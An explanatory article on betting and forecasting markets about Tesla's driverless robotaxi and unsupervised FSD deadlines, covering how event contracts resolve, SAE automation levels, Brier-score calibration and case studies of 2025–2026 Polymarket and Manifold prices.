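# Robotaxi and driverless-car markets as a record of overoptimistic AI forecasts

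## How deadline markets work and what counts as a driverless car

A deadline market is a betting market on whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. People have used such markets, along with private wagers and public forecasting sites, to put odds on when driverless cars would arrive, and many of the dates they bet on passed before the cars did arrive. Tesla has run cars without a human supervisor inside since January 2026, and by November 2026 its driverless service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida. So most of the failed forecasts were wrong about the date. Judging how wrong they were requires understanding what a market price means and how each contract defines "driverless".

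Most of the bets involve three companies. Tesla, Elon Musk's carmaker, sells driving software called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires an attentive human in its "supervised" version but not in its "unsupervised" one. In June 2025 Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in which software drives paying passengers. Waymo is the robotaxi company of Google's parent, Alphabet. According to *Tesla bulls have been waiting years for this day* (Hetzner, 2025), it was already past testing and running a commercial fleet in several cities before Tesla's launch. Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary.

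### Event contracts

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, uses the example of a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on a given day. A buyer who pays 75 cents makes 25 cents if 10 inches fall and loses the 75 cents if only 7 inches fall.

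Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance should value a $1 contract on it at 30 cents. She buys at 20 cents and sells at 40, and when enough people trade this way, the price ends up somewhere near the crowd's estimate. A price of 14 cents therefore means a chance of about 14%, which is called the implied probability. The exchange operator CME Group teaches its customers this conversion in *Start trading Prediction Markets*. The conversion is approximate. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), a study of 353 million trades, cites theoretical work in which the price drifts away from the average belief because traders differ in their preferences.

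Someone then has to decide whether the event happened. This decision, called the resolution, follows the contract's written criteria, which can be much narrower than its title. Polymarket, one of the two large exchanges, warns traders that the title only describes the question and that the rules determine how it resolves. Anyone there can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it. If a second proposal is also disputed, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. Kalshi, the other large exchange, keeps more control over the decision. Its *UFSD*, the terms for a contract on Tesla's unsupervised software, lists the sources that count (including Reuters, Bloomberg and the *New York Times*, but also Tesla and Musk) and lets the exchange review the outcome itself.

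Those terms leave the date blank so that Kalshi can list the same contract repeatedly with different dates. Contracts on one event with successive dates make up a deadline series. A launch by March 31 is also a launch by June 30, so the June contract should never be cheaper than the March one. If March trades at 30 cents and June at 50, traders see about a 20% chance of a launch between those two dates.

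### Real money, play money and no trading at all

People trade with real money on both Kalshi and Polymarket. Le describes Kalshi as operating under the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Polymarket as running on a blockchain that lets people around the world trade under pseudonyms.

Manifold uses play money called mana, which users cannot convert to cash. It also ran a sweepstakes program for a while, but Ahmed reports in *Manifold Predictions Review* that it dropped the program in February 2025 and went back to mana alone. Traders stand to gain mostly reputation. Users write their own markets, so Manifold has questions on narrow topics that a commercial exchange would not list.

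Metaculus forecasters enter a probability, and the site publishes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Administrators can resolve a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, or annul it when one of its assumptions proves false. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market, since nobody buys shares or stakes money.

Because of this, a 20% on one of these sites is only roughly equivalent to a 20% on another. A Metaculus user who thinks a launch has a 1% chance can simply enter 1%. On an exchange where the contract trades at 6 cents, the same person has to put up 94 cents to win 6, and wait until the deadline to collect it. On Manifold, a single user who spends enough can move the price a long way, as a contributor to the forum discussion *predictive performance on metaculus vs manifold markets* pointed out, whereas on Metaculus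 that user's forecast would be just one of those used to calculate the median.

### Who is watching the road

Most resolution problems come from the word "driverless". The usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, four of which matter here.

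| Level | What the system does | What the human has to do | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and supervise throughout | Set conditions |
| 3 | Does all the driving | Stay ready to take over on request | Set conditions |
| 4 | Does all the driving and copes with its own failures, for instance by pulling over | Nothing | Set places and conditions |
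| 5 | The same as Level 4 | Nothing | Wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could drive |

Supervised FSD is a Level 2 system, even if its owner rarely touches the wheel. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, anyone the system requires to pay attention is still driving. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 because they need no human driver but operate only in areas Waymo has chosen, and nobody sells a Level 5 car.

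Staff can support a robotaxi in other ways. A safety monitor is a company employee in the car who watches the road and can stop the car or take over. Remote assistance is advice from staff elsewhere when the car meets something it cannot handle. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a person looking through its cameras tells it that the object is an empty bag. The software still does all the driving. If that person brakes or steers from the office, it is remote driving, which SAE's standard does not count as automation. A pedestrian cannot tell remote assistance from remote driving, because the driver's seat is empty in both cases.

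Under the standard, a system's level describes what the manufacturer designed it to do, and no test establishes it. A system designed for Level 4 stays Level 4 during road trials, even while a test driver supervises it and steps in when needed. A company can therefore truthfully describe its software as Level 4 even if every car has a test driver.

The outcome of a contract usually depends on whether the public can ride without a human supervising, not on how well the car drives. Kalshi's Tesla terms, for example, exclude any mode that requires a licensed driver to be present and watching. If a car crosses Austin without a mistake while an employee sits in it with a stop button, whether a contract pays $1 or nothing may depend on what that employee is there to do.

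The line between Levels 4 and 5 matters just as much for some wagers. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Jeff Atwood describes his $10,000 bet with fellow programmer John Carmack on whether Level 5 cars will be commercially available in major US cities by January 1, 2030. Carmack bet that they will be. On a strict reading, he would lose even if Level 4 taxis operated throughout all of those cities. Promises and market titles almost always use the words "self-driving" and "autonomous", but SAE International advises against both because people use them for several of these situations.

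### Musk's promises, 2016 to 2024

In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. Tesla launched FSD around that time with a video that, Hetzner notes, was staged. In February 2018 Musk said the coast-to-coast drive was six months away at most. In April 2019 he forecast over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, though not everywhere, because of regulators. He later promised the basic functionality of Level 5 for 2020, a car more reliable than a human driver for 2021, and one better than a human for 2023, adding, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." Tesla missed all of these dates. It did release supervised FSD widely in late 2022, roughly when Musk had said it would. In October 2024 he said unsupervised FSD would arrive in Texas and California in 2025.

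Anyone who traded on Tesla deadlines in 2025 could look all this up. A trader might reasonably have treated a new promise from Musk as weak evidence, or even as a sign that what he promised was at least a year away.

### When a price was too optimistic

A price was too optimistic if it was higher than the evidence at the time justified. An event's failure to happen doesn't prove that its price was too optimistic, since events priced at 60% should fail to happen about four times in ten. But we can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of outcomes over many events. For example, events priced at 60% should happen about 60% of the time.

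The usual measure of a single forecast is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a launch fails to happen by its deadline. A forecast of 60% scores 0.6² = 0.36, and a forecast of 15% scores 0.15² = 0.0225, a sixteenth as much. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so on this occasion the 60% forecaster did worse than a coin. Had the launch happened, the scores would have been 0.16 and 0.7225, and the cautious forecaster would have looked foolish.

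Easy questions produce good average Brier scores. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election. Polymarket averaged 0.166 on the national race and 0.040 across 56 state and district contracts, most of which were never in doubt. A market that puts 5% on a series of hopeless deadlines will also score very well, even if its traders know little about cars. The Brier score also doesn't show the direction of an error, so a price that was 30 points too high scores the same as one that was 30 points too low. Subtracting the share of events that happened from the average price shows whether the prices were too optimistic. If ten contracts averaged 40 cents and two paid out, the prices were 20 points too high on average.

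A single miss is some evidence that a market's price was too high, but it doesn't give someone who began by trusting the market a strong reason to stop. If a contract trades at 60 cents, the probability of failure is 0.4 if the price is right and 0.8 if the true chance of success is 20%. One failure therefore doubles the odds in favor of the 20% estimate. Five unrelated failures like this would multiply the odds by 32, and the market's prices would then look hard to defend.

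Misses count as separate evidence only if they are unrelated, and in a deadline series they never are. Suppose contracts for March, June and December trade at 30, 50 and 75 cents, and all three fail because the car arrives the following January. Multiplying their chances of failure as if they were separate events (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.25) gives about 9%, which makes the market look badly wrong. But all three fail whenever the December contract does, and its price implied a 25% chance of that. The three losing contracts reflect a single delay, and markets on the same launch at three different platforms also provide only one outcome.

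Then there is the question of which price to use. Take a trader who believes throughout that a launch has a 10% chance of coming in any given month. She never changes her mind, and no launch comes. Her fair price for "by the deadline" still falls:

| Time left | Fair price | Brier score when the deadline passes unmet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 47% | 0.22 |
| Three months | 27% | 0.07 |
| One month | 10% | 0.01 |

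Reading every contract's price at the same distances from its deadline (six months, three months and one month, if it was trading by then) prevents people from picking the price that suits their argument. Otherwise, a critic can make almost any market look overoptimistic by quoting the highest price the contract ever reached, and a defender can make it look accurate by quoting the last day's price.

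Prices far from the deadline can also be inaccurate. Le fitted the log-odds of outcomes against the log-odds of prices. A slope of 1 means prices are spread out about as much as they should be, and a higher slope means they are too close to 50%. Averaged over Kalshi's categories, the slope was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month out. With no other adjustment, a slope of 1.32 means that a 15-cent price corresponds to a chance of about 9%. Locked-up money can also keep the prices of unlikely events too high. A buyer who is certain that a launch won't happen this year may still refuse to pay 97 cents now for a dollar in December, so "Yes" can stay at 3 cents or more even when nobody expects a launch. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) corrects for this by dividing prices by a discount factor estimated from contracts whose outcome was nearly certain. It also warns that quotes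 in thinly traded long-dated markets may be stale.

Some of the apparent optimism in a low-priced driverless contract with a distant deadline may therefore have nothing to do with cars. How much is unclear, because Le reports no slope for technology launches. A "No" is also not unusual, since only 38% of the resolved Kalshi contracts in that study ended in "Yes".

Each case below separates what the company promised, how the market priced it, and what arrived and when. The record should include markets that resolved "Yes" and markets in which a failed deadline always traded at a low price. Leaving them out would make the argument circular, since any price above zero is too high for an event already known to have failed.

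## The June 2025 market on a driverless Tesla robotaxi

In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would open a robotaxi service in Austin in June. According to Manifold's *Will Tesla launch unsupervised full self driving as a paid service*, he said customers would pay for rides and the cars would run on unsupervised FSD. This promise was more modest than his earlier ones, since it covered one city and the launch was only five months away. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* pointed out that Tesla's written update to investors that April promised only a "pilot launch", which could mean a few cars and a few chosen riders.

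Polymarket listed its contract, "Will Tesla launch a driverless Robotaxi service before July?", in early June. *Tesla’s robotaxi service launched last week* (Hetzner, 2025) dates the first bets to about four weeks before the deadline. Gizmodo's *Tesla Stans Can’t Believe They’re About to Lose a Boatload of Money* puts the listing slightly later, just after Musk named a launch day. Neither article gives an opening price. When the contract became news on June 20, less than $500,000 had been traded.

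Electrek's *Elon Musk said to bet on Tesla delivering Robotaxi in June* reprints the market's rules. The contract paid out if, by the end of June 30, a member of the general public could summon and ride in a Tesla that no human was actively controlling, on board or remotely. An employee could be in the car for emergencies but not "physically positioned to take control". Programs restricted to employees, "invite-only testers" or closed-beta participants did not count.

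### Musk's comment and the jump to 45%

By June 20 Tesla looked likely to launch something on time. Musk had confirmed on May 28 that it was testing cars on Austin's public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. He had since set the launch for "tentatively June 22" and warned that the date could change because "We are being super paranoid about safety" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A group of Texas lawmakers from both parties had asked Tesla to wait until September 1, when new state rules on autonomous vehicles were due to take effect, but their request was not binding.

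Yet the contract traded at 14%. Doubts about the date probably explain only part of that price, because Tesla could launch on time and still not meet the contract's rules. Before the service opened, Sherwood News reported that Tesla had invited its biggest fans and told them a "Tesla Safety Monitor" would sit in the front passenger seat. The contract would pay out only if Tesla opened the service to everyone within days or whoever ruled on the outcome read the rules generously.

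Musk then posted on X that the market was a "money-making opportunity". Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Sees 'Money-Making Opportunity'* (2025) reported that the price rose from 14% to 45%.

The move from 14% to 45% raised the odds fivefold, from about 0.16 to 1 to about 0.82 to 1. That is justified if Musk was five times as likely to write the post when Tesla was about to satisfy the rules as when it wasn't. It's hard to see why he would have been, since he had been publicly confident about self-driving for a decade, including before every deadline he missed. Electrek concluded that he hadn't read the rules, and Gizmodo noted that he never told anyone which side to buy.

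A better argument for buying was that Musk controlled the outcome. Hetzner thought that opening the service to all Austin residents would have changed the result immediately, and Musk could have ordered that on any day in June. One losing trader, quoted in Al-Sibai's *Tesla Fans Rage Against Elon Musk as They Lose Money on Polymarket*, complained that Musk had held all the cards. But Musk had little reason to act for the bettors' benefit. Tesla was worth about $1 trillion, and a serious crash in the first week could have cost its shareholders far more than everyone on Polymarket had at stake.

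### What Tesla launched

The service opened on Sunday, June 22. *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* (Condon, 2025) reported 10 or 12 cars, which picked up passengers only within a limited part of the city. Tesla monitored the cars remotely and put an employee in the passenger seat of each one. Riders used a new app, and the cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to S&P Global's *Tesla's new robo-taxi service in Austin invites early customers* (2025). Waymo, by comparison, had just completed its 10 millionth paid ride.

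Tesla had selected roughly 20 people to ride, mostly prominent online supporters. Fortune described their first impressions as heavily positive, and as unsurprising given who they were. One of the riders was Dan Ives, an analyst who argued that Tesla's shares should be worth twice their price.

In one rider's video, described in *Tesla's Robotaxi Revolution!* (2025), a car in a left-turn lane hesitated, swerved and drove into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Federal safety regulators began looking into it and other incidents from the first day. In another, reported by Sherwood News, a robotaxi headed for a parking space that a UPS truck was already reversing into, and the safety monitor pressed a button on the screen to stop the car.

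On June 27 Tesla also sent a new car from its factory to the buyer's home, about half an hour away, with no employee inside. The delivery was arguably closer to what Musk had promised than the taxi service was, but the contract's rules specifically excluded factory deliveries.

Musk launched the service by the date he gave in January, but it was not "unsupervised" as he had promised. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars quoted in *Tesla's Robotaxi Revolution!*, argued that operating unsupervised was most of the promise. Every robotaxi company has tested, often for years, with an employee on board who can intervene, and he considers removing that employee the biggest milestone in building a robotaxi. Tesla reached that milestone in January 2026, seven months after the launch.

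### Which rule the launch failed

| What the rules required | What Tesla offered by June 30 | Satisfied? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A launch by June 30 | Paid rides from June 22 | Yes |
| Nobody actively driving, on board or remotely | Software drove in normal operation, though outsiders could not check what remote staff did | Probably |
| Nobody "physically positioned to take control" | An employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car | Disputed |
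| Open to the general public, not just employees or invited testers | Rides only for people Tesla had invited | No |

The invitations were the clearest way the service failed to meet the market's rules, and "Yes" bettors put most of their effort into arguing that they didn't disqualify it. One argued that anyone who pays $4.20 for a ride is a customer under consumer protection law and so can't be a tester. Another, who held 825,000 "Yes" shares, used set theory to argue that the rules excluded only invite-only *testers*, and that excluding some invited users does not exclude all of them. He added that rejecting this argument meant rejecting "the logic of this universe", as quoted in Landymore's *Tesla Bros Are Begging Polymarket to Change the Rules*.

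His reading was grammatically correct, but the sentence was meant to exclude small trials with selected riders, and Tesla itself had called this launch a pilot. Towards the end of June, Tesla reportedly began inviting people who weren't influencers, which helps his case a little, though riders still needed an invitation.

Whether the safety monitor broke the rules is harder to decide. The rules allowed a person in the car "for emergency intervention" and specifically forbade only a safety driver in the driver's seat. Electrek thought an employee with a finger on a kill switch plainly broke the rules, while Landymore wrote only that the service "may" fail on this point.

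Later trading suggests that the monitor alone would not have prevented the contract from resolving to "Yes". Polymarket listed another contract with the same requirements but a deadline of October 31. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, shows "Yes" trading at 99.9 cents on that contract by about September 2025, when Tesla still had monitors in its cars. Those traders evidently expected a service with an employee in the passenger seat to count, as long as the public could use it.

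Seth Goldstein, a skeptical analyst at Morningstar, told Condon that the service would be a success when anyone in Austin could download the app and ride, and that he didn't expect this until 2028. If the traders in the October contract were right about public access, his date was more than two years too late.

### Who lost money

The price of "Yes" fell as soon as people saw the launch. Hetzner reproduces a June 23 post by Gordon Johnson, who said the betting odds had plummeted just as stock investors were celebrating. "Yes" was at 2% by the morning of June 30 and below 1% later that day.

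One account had bought 420,000 "Yes" shares at an average of about 12 cents, for a total of about $50,400. If it had sold on the morning of June 30, it would have lost 86% of that money. The account probably belonged to the person whose $50,000 loss Electrek reported. Electrek attributed the loss to following Musk's advice, but the account's average price was below the market price when Musk commented, so it must have bought many of its shares either before the surge or after the collapse. Someone who bought the same number at 45 cents would have lost $189,000.

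Total trading rose from less than $500,000 before Musk's comment to $7.2 million on June 30 and nearly $9 million a few days later. Accrue, which also tracks these markets, puts the final volume at $11.9 million, and Struct puts it at $18 million across 3,832 traders. These figures don't measure what Musk's fans lost, because volume grows every time shares change hands and much of the late trading came from people collecting tiny, nearly certain profits. In one of the last trades on Struct's list, someone paid about $120,000 for "No" shares at 99.9 cents to make $120, the amount the buyer on the other side risked.

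"Yes" holders disputed the "No" outcome twice, which triggered a vote by UMA token holders. The final review was due to end on Thursday, July 3. "Yes" stayed below 1% throughout the appeal, and "No" won. Some losing traders blamed Polymarket, others blamed Musk, and one talked about suing him.

### The July contract

Polymarket had also listed a contract with the same requirements and a July 31 deadline. On June 30, Electrek found it trading at 21%. One trader who had just lost $28,000 on the June contract put another $27,000 on the July one.

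This was a reasonable bet to offer at some price, since Tesla only had to stop choosing its riders, but it didn't do so in time. On July 20, Hetzner (2025) reported in *‘Elon is gambling’* that the service had still not scaled, and cited Elias Martinez, who hosts the FSD Community Tracker, as arguing that the software was nowhere near safe enough for Tesla to remove the monitors. The last trades Struct lists for the July contract are at 99.9 cents for "No". The contract attracted about $2 million in trading, far less than the June one, and Musk hadn't advertised it.

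The 21% price has a Brier score of 0.044, but the July miss adds little evidence beyond the June one, because Tesla was still running the same restricted pilot.

### The same launch on Manifold

Manifold users had been betting on the June launch for longer, with play money and in much smaller numbers. Their main market, "Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?", required a Level 4 service that the public could use without a safety driver. The probability was 24% on May 25, when the market had 29 traders, and still 10% on July 1.

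By July 1 the deadline had passed and traders knew what Tesla had launched, so they were betting only on how the market's creator would rule. He ruled "No" the next day because of the safety monitor. "The fact that they ride in the passenger seat is the thinnest cover imaginable", he wrote. He left open whether the invited riders were a "closed testing group", the point on which the Polymarket contract most clearly failed. One trader objected that Tesla had only ever announced a pilot, so a launch with a monitor on board was exactly "as planned". The creator replied that his criteria had not changed since he opened the market.

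The creator of another market, on a paid, unsupervised service in June, canceled it on April 29 because traders could not agree on what "unsupervised" meant. One trader argued that even Waymo's cars don't qualify, since staff sometimes advise them remotely. The creator decided that either ruling would favor people who had read the word a particular way.

Other Manifold users had written more lenient questions. Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* had a deadline of August 31, and its creator mentions a price of 31% that summer. He also admits that when he and others wrote their Tesla markets, nobody had considered that there might be a monitor in the passenger seat. In Manifold's *Will Tesla offer a Robo-Taxi service by the end of 2025?*, the creator ruled two days after the launch that a service for selected outsiders, including influencers, would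 count. Even a trader who predicted the June launch perfectly would therefore have needed to know each market's criteria.

### Was the price ever far too high?

Miller (2026) argues in *Automated Driving on Polymarket* that many Polymarket traders worry about whether Tesla's technology will work when they should worry about regulators, and that they consistently overestimate what Tesla will deliver in the near term. The June contract's prices support this common view much less well than its millions of dollars in trading, famous promoter and "No" outcome suggest.

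| Date in 2025 | Market | Price | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 25 | Manifold, "as planned" | 24% | 0.058 |
| June 20, before Musk's comment | Polymarket, before July | 14% | 0.020 |
| June 20, after Musk's comment | Polymarket, before July | 45% | 0.203 |
| June 30, morning | Polymarket, before July | 2% | 0.0004 |
| July 1 | Manifold, "as planned" | 10% | 0.010 |

The outcome doesn't show that a price of 14% was overoptimistic ten days before the deadline. The contract was 86% likely to fail if the right price was 14% and 95% likely to fail if it was 5%, so its failure favors the lower figure by a factor of only 1.1. Still, 14% was arguably a few points too high, because Tesla was planning a launch for invited riders and the rules excluded invited testers. A trader who was sure of this could have bought "No" at 86 cents and earned 16% in ten days. Nobody had pushed the price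 lower, perhaps just because few people were trading.

Forty-five percent was far too high. It came from a single post, and anyone who read the rules and bought "No" at 55 cents would have made an 82% return by the end of the month. Landymore describes the surge as brief, and Johnson's post shows that the price was falling by June 23 at the latest, so the worst of the mispricing lasted about three days.

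The market's first weeks are harder to judge. A few enthusiasts could have held the price up in early June, when little money had been bet on either side. Manifold's 24% in late May is the closest thing to an early price, and it is too low for a crowd that took Musk at his word. The Polymarket contract also opened too late to have a price three or six months before its deadline, when one would expect the most optimism.

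Miller's explanation doesn't fit this case well either. Texas regulators did not stop the launch, and the lawmakers who wanted a delay didn't get one. The contract failed because Tesla chose its riders. It presumably did that, and kept an employee in every car, because it didn't yet trust its software with strangers. Traders who worried about the technology were right to. Most of them priced that risk sensibly for June, though Sherwood News reports that until the launch they were much more hopeful about unsupervised FSD by the end of the year.

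## Tesla unsupervised self-driving by the end of 2025, and the deadlines that followed

Another Polymarket contract let traders bet on whether Tesla would launch unsupervised FSD by December 31, 2025. Musk had set this deadline in his October 2024 forecast for the Model 3 and Model Y in Texas and California.

The contract's rules, which Struct reproduces, set three conditions. Tesla had to call the feature "Full Self-Driving" or something equivalent. The car had to drive on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, or at least with nobody inside expected to watch the road. And Tesla had to make the feature "broadly accessible", which it could do by opening a robotaxi service to the public, offering the feature on new cars, or updating the software in cars it had already sold. A service didn't count if it needed a human, in the car or elsewhere, to supervise continuously or stay ready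 to intervene at any moment.

Electrek called these rules arguably stricter than those of the June robotaxi contract. They were stricter on safety monitors, since an employee in the passenger seat with a stop button is hard to describe as anything but ready to intervene. They were looser in other ways. They named no city or state, a robotaxi service would count in place of a release to owners, and Tesla had seven months to meet them.

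### From 75% to 7%

Polymarket opened the unsupervised FSD contract on May 30, 2025, and the price of "Yes" peaked at 75%, according to the cryptocurrency news site BitPush's *Tesla to Release Unsupervised FSD Within the Year*. Molla reports in *After Tesla earnings, prediction markets think unsupervised FSD is less likely* that the price stayed high until Tesla launched its robotaxis in late June with monitors on board. On June 30, when the robotaxi contract was about to expire almost worthless, Electrek found the unsupervised FSD contract still at 59%.

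In October Musk told investors that Tesla had "clarity" on achieving unsupervised FSD. Traders evidently weren't reassured, since Molla reports that the price fell that week to its lowest level since the contract opened. Former leaders of Tesla's self-driving work had also stopped believing that Tesla would meet the 2025 deadline. On November 6, according to a trader's market on Manifold, Musk said that Tesla had solved autonomy or was "within a few months" of solving the unsupervised kind. A few months from then would run past the deadline. By the morning of December 14, "Yes" had fallen to 7%.

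Most of the fall can be explained by the shrinking time left before the deadline, even if traders never lost faith in the promise. A 59% chance over six months is equivalent to a chance of about 14% in each month. Someone who held to that monthly estimate throughout would have paid 59 cents at the end of June, 36 cents at the end of September, 14 cents at the end of November and 8 cents on December 14. The actual price that morning was 7 cents.

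There is weak evidence that traders did become more skeptical in the autumn. One Polymarket account, sanqo, bought "Yes" for three months before mid-December at an average of 17 cents, while the unchanging trader's price would have averaged about 25 cents over the same period. But sanqo may simply have bought on days when the price dipped. The clearest correction came around the June launch, when people saw that Tesla still wanted an employee in every car, and it left the price at 59%.

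### The surge in December

On December 14, several people posted on X that they had seen a Tesla Model Y robotaxi driving around Austin with nobody in it. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, shared a video and added, "And so it begins!" BitPush reports that the odds of "Yes" jumped from 7% to 54%, then fell back to 24%.

The sighting was better evidence than Musk's post about the June contract. A company that sends empty cars onto public roads takes a real risk and is unlikely to do so unless it is close to a launch, whereas Musk can post whenever he likes. As a Manifold trader noted, Tesla's fourth-quarter report dates the start of its driverless tests to December, so the sighting was not a stunt.

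Still, 54% was far too high, because only 17 days remained and the rules required a service that the public could use. Before its June launch, Tesla took 25 days to go from Musk's confirmation of tests with empty driver's seats to a small pilot with invited riders and monitors. "Yes" was worth 54 cents in mid-December only if Tesla was more likely than not to do something harder in less time, over Christmas. A trader who bought "No" for 46 cents at the peak more than doubled her money by New Year.

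BitPush found it suspicious that the account sanqo didn't sell during the surge, when selling would have more than tripled its money, and the article's headline suggests inside information. If the account's owner did have inside information, it was about a launch that came after the deadline. Anyone who held "Yes" shares until then lost all the money they had paid for them. In the last trades that Struct lists, "No" traded at 99.8 and 99.9 cents.

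### Was 59% too high?

Tesla removed the monitors from its first few Austin cars in January 2026, within weeks of the deadline, but the contract paid nothing for that. Fortune (2025) contrasted such contracts with shares, which can keep their value when a company misses a target because investors still expect the money to come later.

The 59% price looks more reasonable given how narrowly Tesla missed the deadline. A trader who gave 59% to the second half of 2025 and most of the rest to early 2026 was roughly right about when Tesla would start running cars without anyone inside. The "No" is also only weak evidence against her forecast, since a miss is just 1.6 times as likely if the true probability was 35% as it is if the probability was 59%.

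A stronger reason to think the price was too high is that the rules required Tesla to meet all of three conditions. It had to remove its monitors, open the unsupervised service to the public, and operate without remote staff ready to step in. Suppose a trader in June gave Tesla a 60% chance of removing the monitors by December and, if it did, a 60% chance of meeting the other conditions. Her price should have been 36%. To justify 59%, she would have needed to put each chance at about 77%, when Tesla had just launched the service with an employee in every car.

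So 59% was probably too high, perhaps by 20 points, and the error came as much from misreading the rules as from believing Musk. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. Few people were in a position to correct it. Struct lists 2,255 traders and about $1 million in volume over the contract's life, compared with $18 million for the June robotaxi contract that Musk had promoted.

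Polymarket also listed this event with earlier deadlines. Struct puts the volume at $298,000 for the June 30 contract and $185,000 for the October 31 contract, and both ended with "No" at 99.9 cents. Because these were earlier deadlines in the same series, they add nothing to the case against the traders. The October contract attracted 2,084 traders, almost as many as the December one, but many of its last trades were purchases of 1 to 35 cents' worth of "Yes" at a tenth of a cent, so the number of traders is a poor guide to how many people had thought about the question.

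### Manifold's markets on 2025

Manifold users, who bet play money, had several markets on the same promise, and the prices were much lower. These markets differ too much from the real-money ones to show that play-money bettors were more skeptical of Musk's promise.

*Will Tesla achieve unsupervised FSD in 2025?* was the market closest to what Musk said. It had 55 traders and stood at 13% in September 2025. It required that Model 3 or Model Y owners be able to use the software with no human involvement in at least part of Texas and part of California. Even a successful robotaxi service in Austin would not have counted. With a much harder condition and less than four months left, 13% was, if anything, too high.

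By mid-December the price had fallen only to 10%, though Tesla had only about two weeks left to release the software to owners in two states. Tesla missed the deadline, and in April 2026 Musk was still guessing at a date for customers' cars. The Brier score for that 10% is just 0.01, but the price was at least several points too high for something so unlikely. Traders' doubts about how the market would be resolved may explain part of the error. One trader had sold all of his "No" shares because he feared "a YES resolution from some AI hype nonsense". Another had posted eight borderline cases for the market's creator to settle, including what would happen if the software worked in only one state. The creator confirmed that a single street in each state would be enough.

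The earliest forecast comes from a Manifold market on the June launch. In February 2025, more than four months ahead, traders put the chance of a paid, unsupervised service in Austin that June at 29%, much lower than they would have if they had trusted Musk's timetable. Tesla's pilot did not meet the market's condition that rides take place without human supervision, and a "No" resolution would give the 29% forecast a Brier score of 0.08.

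Manifold's market *Tesla launches unsupervised FSD service in Austin by December 31, 2025* gave a different deadline, July 31, in its criteria. A saved copy shows the market at 10%, which might reflect traders' forecast about Tesla or their guess about which date the creator would apply.

The other, *When will Tesla launch unsupervised full self driving?*, copied Polymarket's three conditions almost word for word and offered eleven deadlines, from the end of August 2025 to the end of June 2026. Traders asked what "broadly accessible" meant and whether a service confined to part of a country would qualify. One predicted that Tesla would meet the conditions when it removed the monitors from its Austin cars. Tesla would probably not announce when it reduced remote monitoring, the trader added, so the market should rely on what a rider could see. The creator canceled the market on August 31,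 saying he wasn't willing to do the work of clarifying it, but people continued to trade real money on Polymarket's version.

### The deadlines in 2026

The day after the empty car appeared in Austin, Polymarket listed two new deadlines under the same rules. On January 12, 2026, "Yes" stood at 29% for March 31 and 44% for June 30, according to a copy of the Polymarket page *Tesla launches unsupervised full self driving (FSD) by...?* Trading in the two contracts had totaled about $433,000.

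Together, the two prices implied a 15% chance of a launch between April and June, and a 56% chance of a later launch or none at all. Traders had become more cautious since the previous summer. A 44% chance over five and a half months comes to about 10% a month, compared with the 14% a month implied by the price on June 30, 2025. The monthly chance had fallen even though Tesla was in a better position, because it was now testing cars with nobody in them. This suggests that traders learned something from the missed deadline, although too late to improve the December contract's forecast.

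The caution seems to have been brief. *Tesla Unsupervised FSD Launch Timeline Forecast*, an undated, machine-written analysis from early 2026, quotes Polymarket prices of 53% for a launch by March and 71% for one by June. Its own forecasts deserve little weight, but the quoted prices show how traders' opinions had changed. The chance of a launch by March had risen by 24 points, while the chance of one between April and June had hardly changed, from 15% to 18%. The chance of a later launch or none had roughly halved, to 29%. Tesla's removal of its first monitors in January would explain such a rise. If the prices date from after that, they also mean that many traders doubted whether a few unsupervised cars would count as a launch.

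They had reason to, because by about mid-March, a Manifold trader wrote, Tesla had never had more than seven unsupervised cars. On a call with investors in April, Musk was asked when customers would get the software in their own cars. Tesla North's *Tesla Aims for Q4 Unsupervised FSD Release to Customers* (2026) quotes his reply: "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the, Fourth quarter." He wanted to release it region by region, in case unusual features of a city, such as a particularly complex intersection, caused trouble. This left the robotaxi service as the only realistic way to meet Polymarket's third condition by the June deadline. The service did grow in June 2026, when Tesla began unsupervised operations across the Austin metropolitan area, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches unsupervised robo-taxi operations across Austin metro area in Texas*.

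On these facts, "Yes" had a good case for June 30, unless remote staff were supervising the cars continuously, and a weaker case for March 31. How the two contracts resolved on Polymarket is unconfirmed, so the table gives a Brier score for each possible result. The prices come from news reports and the saved page, which cover only scattered dates.

| Deadline | Six months before | Three months before | One month before | Result | Brier score |
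| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 30, 2025 | Not yet open | Not yet open | No reported price | No | None |
| October 31, 2025 | Not yet open | No reported price | No reported price | No | None |
| December 31, 2025 | 59% | No reported price | No reported price; 7% on December 14 | No | 0.35 at 59%; 0.005 at 7% |
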